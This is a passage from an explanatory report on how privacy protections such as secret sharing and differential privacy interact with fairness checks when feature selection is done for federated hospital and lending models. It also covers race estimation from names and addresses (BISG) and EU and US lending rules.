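An hour is acceptable for a selection that a group of hospitals makes once a year. The selected features also gave slightly more accurate models than the full set on all three data sets. However, the method can miss useful combinations of features, as can other filters of its kind. Li and colleagues did not attempt selection with a reinforcement-learning agent, which would take far longer because it would have to train and score a model on secret shares for every subset it tried.

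The protection also depends on the three servers having independent operators. Any two of them can combine their shares and read every record, so the hospitals would need to choose operators that are unlikely to collude.

A less demanding compromise is to hide only the individual contributions to a total. The cardiovascular review includes a survival study that did this with secret shares, and its model ranked patients as accurately as one trained on pooled data. FedCAPS could use the same technique when clients score candidates, because the server needs only the weighted total. The lists that clients send at the start would still be exposed.

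Even perfect secrecy during feature selection does not hide which features were selected. Clinicians who use the model have to know which tests to order, and that list can provide clues about who was in the data.

### Making the choice slightly random

Differential privacy adds randomness to feature selection to limit what the result reveals about any one person. *Differentially Private High-dimensional Variable Selection via Integer Programming* (2025) gives the standard definition. In its strictest form, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, where the designer chooses ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.105. If an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a patient's record is in the data, seeing the result can raise that to at most 52.5 percent.

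The usual tool for private selection is the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) gives the formula. The mechanism chooses a feature with score u with probability proportional to

exp(εu / 2Δ).

*On the Computational Complexity of Private High-dimensional Model Selection* (2023) defines the sensitivity Δ as the most that one person's record can change any score. Changing one record therefore changes exp(εu / 2Δ) by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The mechanism divides this number by the total for all features to get a probability. That total can move the opposite way by up to the same factor, so the probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

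If a score is an average of one value between 0 and 1 per person, Δ is 1 divided by the number of records. The last column gives the chance that the mechanism picks the best of a lender's 150 features, assuming that ε is 0.1, the best feature scores 0.30 and every other feature scores 0.25.

| Records | Δ | Odds of the best feature against one rival | Chance of picking the best of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
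| 100 | 0.01 | 1.3 to 1 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 12 to 1 | 7.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | 148 to 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 72 billion to 1 | almost 100% |

With 100 records, the choice is barely better than picking a feature at random, which would find the best one 0.7 percent of the time. The randomness would hardly affect a large bank, but a clinic for a rare disease would be selecting features almost at random. Its patients are also the people who could be hurt most if their membership in the dataset leaked.

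Choosing several features weakens the privacy guarantee. *Nearly-Linear Time Private Hypothesis Selection with the Optimal Approximation Factor* (2025) states the basic rule that ε values add up over repeated uses of the same data. Ten choices with ε = 0.1 each give a total of 1, which could raise the outsider's 50 percent to 73 percent. Keeping the total at 0.1 limits each of the ten choices to 0.01, which lowers the odds with 1,000 records back to 1.3 to 1.

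The mechanism could instead choose a whole subset at once, but the number of possible subsets is enormous. *Faster Differentially Private Top-k Selection* (2024) gives a standard bound on how far the chosen option's score can fall below the best. For subsets of ten features from 150, with 1,000 records and ε = 0.1, the bound guarantees with 95 percent probability only that the shortfall is at most 0.75, which is useless for a score between 0 and 1. With 100,000 records, the bound drops to 0.0075. Practical methods also need shortcuts because they cannot score every subset.

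Privacy is harder to protect with a reinforcement-learning agent, because it learns from hundreds or thousands of scores. If a FedCAPS client released 300 scores with ε = 0.1 each, the total ε under the basic rule would be 30, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the client would still have to add a lot of noise to each score. The sensitivity may also be larger than 1 divided by the number of records, since adding one patient to the training data can change the model's predictions for other patients.

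Once data have left a client with a differential privacy guarantee, no later use of them can weaken it. A client could therefore add noise to its list of scored subsets once, and the server could then train its networks and run its agent without further privacy loss. Only the clients' later checks would add to the total. Liu, Zhe and colleagues did not try this approach.

In principle, hospitals could also combine both protections. Ten hospitals with 100 patients each could calculate the scores on secret shares of their combined 1,000 records and make a single random choice. The odds in favour of the better feature would be 12 to 1, compared with 1.3 to 1 for a hospital choosing alone.

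### Do real projects select features together?

Several federated hospital projects now use real records, but in most of them people chose the features or fixed them in advance.

The Cancer AI Alliance links four large US cancer centres, and its platform holds data on more than a million patients, according to Dana-Farber, a member. Another member, Fred Hutch (2026), reports that the alliance was running eight pilot projects in March 2026. One aims to predict which patients with cancer in their bones need early radiation. Its leader plans to choose a model structure using Fred Hutch's data, then send the model to the other three centres for training. If that structure includes the list of inputs, data from Fred Hutch's patients alone will have determined which inputs the model uses for patients at all four centres.

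In September 2026, seven European hospitals were testing DataTools4Heart, a federated platform for heart disease. ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* describes work that at that stage mostly dealt with inconsistent coding and missing data, and it does not mention joint feature selection. The US National Cancer Institute funds four centres to adapt a medical language model for matching patients to clinical trials (NCI, *Federated Learning*). Each centre shares only its adjustments to the model, and the project does not involve choosing from a table of features.

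*An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, a study of anal cancer, used expert consensus and published research to choose features instead of automated selection, because methods such as the lasso can be unreliable on small and varied data sets. This also meant that the choice of features revealed nothing about the study's patients.

Of these projects, the closest to joint selection is a model of deaths after heart-valve procedures at 16 Dutch hospitals, which the cardiovascular review also covers. It used the lasso, which selects features by setting some weights to zero. The federated model's AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.65 for models trained at single hospitals and 0.68 for one trained on the pooled data. But averaging the hospitals' weights can undo some of the selection. If one hospital sets a feature's weight to zero and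 another sets it to 0.3, the average is above zero and the feature stays in the model, unless the server removes small weights afterwards.

Joint selection is lacking partly for practical reasons. Clients usually have to record the same features in the same way before they can train together. *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* assumes that they already do. Clients have often agreed on a list of features by the time training starts.

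Differential privacy is also rare in practice. *Federated Analysis With Differential Privacy in Oncology Research* describes a trial of it at three French hospital centres (Toulouse, Reims and Foch). Its researchers knew of no earlier real-world study that had combined differential privacy with federated analysis. They compared lung-cancer care before and after the first wave of COVID-19, and did not select features for a predictive model.

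Banks are further behind. Swift, the cooperative that carries messages between banks, ran a federated experiment with 13 financial institutions (Swift, 2025). The shared model found twice as many known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data, but all ten million transactions were artificial, and tests on real ones were only planned. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes a design in which each bank starts with a copy of Swift's existing model, so the banks would probably inherit its features instead of choosing their own. *Project AIKYA* (J.P. Morgan) describes a similar proof of concept that J.P. Morgan and BNY ran for spotting unusual transactions.

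PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026) reported in November that five banks in Singapore had begun pooling their transaction data to identify scams. All these bank projects look for fraud or unusual payments, and none is used to decide who gets a loan.

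## Do privacy protection and fairness checks get in each other's way?

Measuring a gap between two groups requires knowing who belongs to each. A lender that has never asked applicants their race can't calculate a disparate-impact ratio by race, so it can't reward a feature selector for improving that ratio. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for this situation, gives two common reasons for the missing data. European data protection law restricts collecting information such as ethnic origin and religion, and some people leave their gender out of health surveys because they consider it private or irrelevant.

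Almost all the evidence on this conflict concerns predictive models in general or lenders' practices. The closest example to a reinforcement-learning selector is a model search that one lender's engineer described in an interview.

### Guessing race from a name and an address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), US lenders' standard way of estimating race from surnames and addresses, comes from research on racial disparities in healthcare. For each racial group, it multiplies the share of people with a given surname who belong to that group by the share of the group who live in the person's area. It then divides each result by the sum of the results for all groups to get the probability that the person belongs to that group.

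Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 1,000 Black residents of the country and 1 in every 1,000 white residents. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.5 × 0.003 = 0.0015 for Black and 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 for white, so the applicant has a 0.0015 / 0.002 = 75 percent chance of being Black. A lender can use this probability directly or assign the applicant to the most likely group.

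*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) uses data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race to test a version that also uses first names. The first column of figures is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Group | Share of the group guessed correctly | Share of people guessed to be in the group who are in it |
|---|---|---|
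| White | 91% | 86% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 74% |
| Black | 65% | 74% |
| Asian | 57% | 67% |
| Other | 13% | 20% |

The method labelled almost a third of Black voters as white. To see how such errors affect a measured gap, Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for people of the same age group and sex in the same zip code. Black voters' premiums averaged $2.66 more than white voters' when the researchers used reported race, and $3.42 more when they used the method's guesses.

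Guessing race widened the measured gap between Black and white people's premiums because the errors depend on where people live. A method that uses addresses is more likely to recognise Black people in mostly Black areas, and premiums vary by area too. Mixing up the groups would otherwise have shrunk the gap to $1.71. The people guessed to be Black included many white people, which would have lowered that group's expected premium to $2.08 above the true white average. The people guessed to be white included many Black people, which would have raised theirs to $0.37 above it. For Hispanic voters, guessing lowered the measured gap slightly, from $3.55 to $3.32.

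Guessing race from addresses could mislead a selector whose reward includes the gap between groups. If the guesses exaggerate the part of the gap that comes from location, the reward will exaggerate the benefit of dropping a postcode rating. Guessing also leaves out most other groups. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about fairness work at US lenders. They report that lenders have an established way to guess race but none for most other characteristics, such as disability.

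### Fair to the guessed groups, unfair to the real ones

In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can treat guessed groups identically and still treat the real groups differently. They suspect that researchers already knew this informally but could not find a published proof. The example below adapts their counterexample to loan applications, with 100 applicants in each group and credit scores from 0 to 100.

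| Credit score | 0–25 | 25–50 | 50–75 | 75–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants really in group A | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Applicants really in group B | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Group the lender guesses | A | A | B | B |
| Approved after the correction | no | yes | no | yes |

The lender guesses each applicant's group from the score and is right for 180 of the 200. To equalize approval rates between the guessed groups, it adds 30 points to the scores in guessed group A, subtracts 20 from those in guessed group B, and approves anyone who ends up above 55. It approves half of each guessed group, 40 of the 80 people in A and 60 of the 120 in B. But it approves 60 percent of the people actually in A and only 40 percent of those actually in B.

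The correction still helped. If the lender had approved the 100 applicants with the highest scores, it would have approved 20 people in group A and 80 in group B, a gap of 60 points. The correction reduced the gap to 20 points and reversed its direction, but the lender's own test showed no gap.

A lender can also go wrong by designing a correction with real group labels and then applying it with guessed labels. In a second counterexample, a rule gives both groups the same distribution of scores when it uses the real labels. When it uses guessed labels, 25 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other score above a certain level.

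Generali Lince and colleagues' own method uses the probability that a person belongs to each group, instead of a yes-or-no guess. It doesn't require knowing anyone's group when the model is in use, but someone must first estimate those probabilities from records that include people's real groups. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) tries to do without such records by looking for hidden clusters of people in the data. According to the paper, errors in finding the clusters may limit the protection for the real groups.

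Another option is to ignore group labels and improve predictions for the people the model predicts worst. Wang, Yin and colleagues warn that these people's outcomes may simply be hard to predict. In lending, for example, they might be people with clean records who lost their jobs unexpectedly. A selector could fill its whole quota of features trying to improve these predictions without helping any disadvantaged group.

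### What European law allows

The European Union amended its AI Act in July 2026 to let more organisations use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, which include credit-scoring systems. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the permission to a new Article 4a and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. A bank that buys its scoring model can now rely on the permission, as the company that built the model already could.

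The permission covers what data protection law calls special categories, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not on that list, so a lender can test for gaps between men and women under the ordinary rules. Special category data can be used only when "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had proposed the looser word "necessary", but the Council and the Parliament insisted on the stricter test.

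The organisation must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict any other use of the data, with strong security such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
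- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Adding a fairness term to a selector's reward would probably qualify as bias correction, as long as the organisation could show that the search needed real group labels. The condition that the data be deleted could cause trouble later. Monjezi and colleagues found that a change in the population can open a new gap, and a lender that has deleted its applicants' ethnicity would have to collect it again to notice. If the lender supplies the data, the ban on access by other parties may also rule out the arrangement that REFRESH makes possible, in which an outside firm holds the sensitive data and returns only fairness scores.

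Separate approval cut-offs for each group fit poorly with the new article. The lender would need to know each applicant's group to make every decision, so it could never permanently delete that data.

Guessing ethnicity does not avoid these rules, because a guess can itself be sensitive data. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) notes that the law may prohibit even accurate guesses. It advises against storing a guessed attribute or using it to make decisions about individuals, and would limit guessing to internal audits and to cases where the organisation already holds the attribute lawfully.

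### How American lenders handle the data

US mortgage lenders must collect and report applicants' race and ethnicity, but for other consumer loans, according to Xin and colleagues, Regulation B generally bars lenders from collecting them. Black and colleagues say that lenders can still ask borrowers, presumably because the regulation has an exception for lenders that test their own compliance. Few do, because the law requires lenders that collect the data to test for discrimination, and regulators have accepted guesses of borrowers' race instead.

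Many lenders also keep the data they have away from the people who build their models, and a separate team tests each finished model. One engineer told Black and colleagues that when a model failed, the builders had to change it without seeing the test results, so they did not know what to change.

The usual correction is drop-one analysis, a simple form of feature selection. The lender removes one feature, retrains the model, measures the disparity, then puts the feature back and tries the next. This can miss proxies that come in pairs, because the model can rely on one when the other is removed. Several interviewees said the method no longer works for complex models.

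A few firms build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2 percent of the best. Others accept no loss of performance, which leaves them very few fairer models to choose from.

### Could the reward itself be unequal treatment?

US law prohibits lenders from treating people differently because of race, known as disparate treatment. If a feature selector's reward includes the approval gap between Black and white applicants, race influences the choice of features, even though the finished model does not take race as an input.

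The people Black and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether firms may use demographic data to build less discriminatory models. A lawyer at one bank said that people in the industry don't think they can, at least not directly. An engineer at another firm had used demographic data as a repeated reward in a search that swapped features and changed model settings. The firm's lawyers approved because the data was used only to measure each result and did not directly alter the model. A reinforcement-learning selector with a fairness reward would use demographic data in almost exactly the same way.

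One firm's legal approval is not a court ruling, and the interviews took place before the 2026 change to Regulation B. The best argument for the engineer's method is that two applicants with the same selected features get the same decision, whatever their race. The strongest objection is that the lender chose those features partly for their effect on racial groups, and some applicants would have got loans under the features it rejected.

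In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a related case about employment rather than credit, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better than minority candidates. Identifiable people had already taken that exam and earned their results. A lender that compares feature subsets before anyone applies takes nothing away from a known person, which may be enough to distinguish its situation from *Ricci*.

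Black and colleagues think lenders are too cautious about such methods, though they leave the legal argument to other work. Whether or not the caution is justified, its downside is that it leaves most lenders with drop-one analysis.

### Repeated fairness tests reveal who is in which group

One institution in the interviews gave its model builders a tool that reports bias without showing them anyone's race. The institution limits how often they can use the tool, because someone who ran it 150 times could start to work out the demographic data from the results.

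The simplest way to learn an applicant's group from a fairness check is to submit two models that differ only in their decision about that applicant. If approving the applicant raises group B's approval rate, the applicant is in group B. A selector's log can reveal the same information even if the selector wasn't trying to learn it. Suppose the log covers 1,000 past applicants and records who each candidate model would approve and the exact gap in approval rates between the groups. If the group sizes are known, each entry gives one linear equation about who belongs to which group. Entries for a thousand sufficiently different models would be enough to work out everyone's group. Real models make similar decisions, so more entries might be needed, but an agent can easily try many thousands of feature subsets.

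Rounding the gap would make this harder, and differential privacy would limit it by adding noise. In a group of 100 people, one person's record can change the approval rate by about a percentage point, so the noise must be large enough to hide a change of that size. The table gives the average size of the noise in the smaller group's approval rate for a total ε of 1, using the basic rule that ε values add up.

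| People in the smaller group | One fairness check | 100 fairness checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 point | 100 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 0.01 points | 1 point |

Even for a small group, a lender can measure the fairness gap once, as a final check, without too much noise. Measuring it afresh for every feature subset in a search would make the results too noisy, although more careful privacy accounting would reduce the noise somewhat. The lender could ease the problem by searching for accuracy first and measuring the gap only for a few finalists, but then the measurements wouldn't guide the search toward fairer subsets.

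### Differential privacy can cost small groups more accuracy

Adding noise to training can also make the model itself less fair. The usual method limits how much each person's record can change the model's weights, then adds noise.

Suppose data from 900 people in group A each move a model weight up by 1, and data from 100 people in group B, whom the model currently serves badly, each move it down by 10. The total is 900 − 1,000 = −100, so the weight moves down, in group B's favour. If privacy protection caps each person's effect at 2, group A still moves the weight up by 900, but group B moves it down by only 200, so the weight goes up instead. The cap most affects people with unusual data, who are often in smaller groups.

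In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov trained a model to classify gender from photographs. It was less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and training with differential privacy widened the gap. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2021), by Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, tested private models on chest X-rays and on predicting death in hospital. These models were much less accurate than non-private ones, and large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on their predictions.

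Neither study applied privacy protection to feature selection, but the same problem would probably arise if one did. If a hospital scores features on all its patients, a small group has little influence on which are chosen. If it scores them separately for a group of 100, the noise added for privacy makes that group's selection nearly random, as it does for a clinic with only 100 records.

### Fairness constraints can expose the people they are meant to help

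Fairness constraints can also weaken privacy. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (Chang and Shokri, 2021) found that training models to meet a fairness constraint made membership inference easier, especially for the disadvantaged group. The more biased the training data were, the more privacy that group lost.

A small example shows why this can happen. A model predicts correctly for 90 percent of group A, but general patterns in the data give it correct predictions for only 14 of the 20 people in group B. When a constraint requires equal accuracy in training, the model memorises four more people in group B and reaches 18 of 20. Its accuracy on new people in group B is still only 70 percent. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a person in group B was in the training data at 50 percent. Seeing a correct prediction for that person raises the estimate to 56 percent. Without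 the constraint, the estimate would have stayed at 50 percent.

Memorising these cases also doesn't help new applicants from group B. Measuring the gap on held-out records guards against feature subsets that look fair by luck. It would also discourage memorising, so in this case the same precaution helps both fairness and privacy.

Federated learning raises another problem, because keeping records private also hides the source of a bias. In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (2023), Chang and Shokri found that a few biased clients can spread their bias to all the others through a small number of the shared model's weights. This bias was greater than in a model trained on everyone's pooled records. A hospital with sound records could therefore get a less fair model by joining, and could not inspect the other hospitals' records to find out why. It could still test the shared model on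 its own patients if it knew which groups they belonged to.

### When one change helps both

Some features have no useful purpose and reveal something private. The choice of card design in the earlier credit example is one such feature, and Galhotra and colleagues' causal tests would keep it. Privacy is still a good reason to drop it, and dropping it also prevents an imperfect model from using it as a proxy for sex.

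Secure computation can also make fairness tests possible without collecting sensitive data in one place. Suppose ten hospitals each have 12 patients from a minority group, too few to measure an error rate reliably. Each hospital could count how many of these patients became ill and how many of those the model missed, then split both counts into secret shares. The servers would add up the shares and publish only the totals for all 120 patients. No hospital would reveal its own counts, though each would still need to know its patients' groups.

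In *Enforcing Constraints for Machine Learning Systems via Declarative Feature Selection* (2021), Neutatz, Biessmann and Abedjan describe a system where users set limits on measures such as accuracy, fairness and privacy, and the system looks for features that satisfy all of them. They found that feature selection can help meet such combinations of limits, but that the best method depends on the task.

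Small differences can determine whether any subset meets every limit. The table adds an invented privacy measure to the lender's three subsets from the earlier example. This measure is the AUC of a model that predicts an applicant's race from the selected features.

| Subset | AUC for repayment | Gap between groups | AUC for guessing race |
|---|---|---|---|
| With postcode rating | 0.780 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
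| Third subset | 0.765 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| With job tenure | 0.760 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

If the lender requires an AUC of at least 0.76 for predicting repayment, a gap of at most 0.10, and an AUC of at most 0.70 for guessing race, the job-tenure subset meets all three requirements. If the lender raises the minimum repayment AUC to 0.765, no subset does. The lender would then have to accept slightly worse predictions, let race be guessed more accurately, or look for better features.
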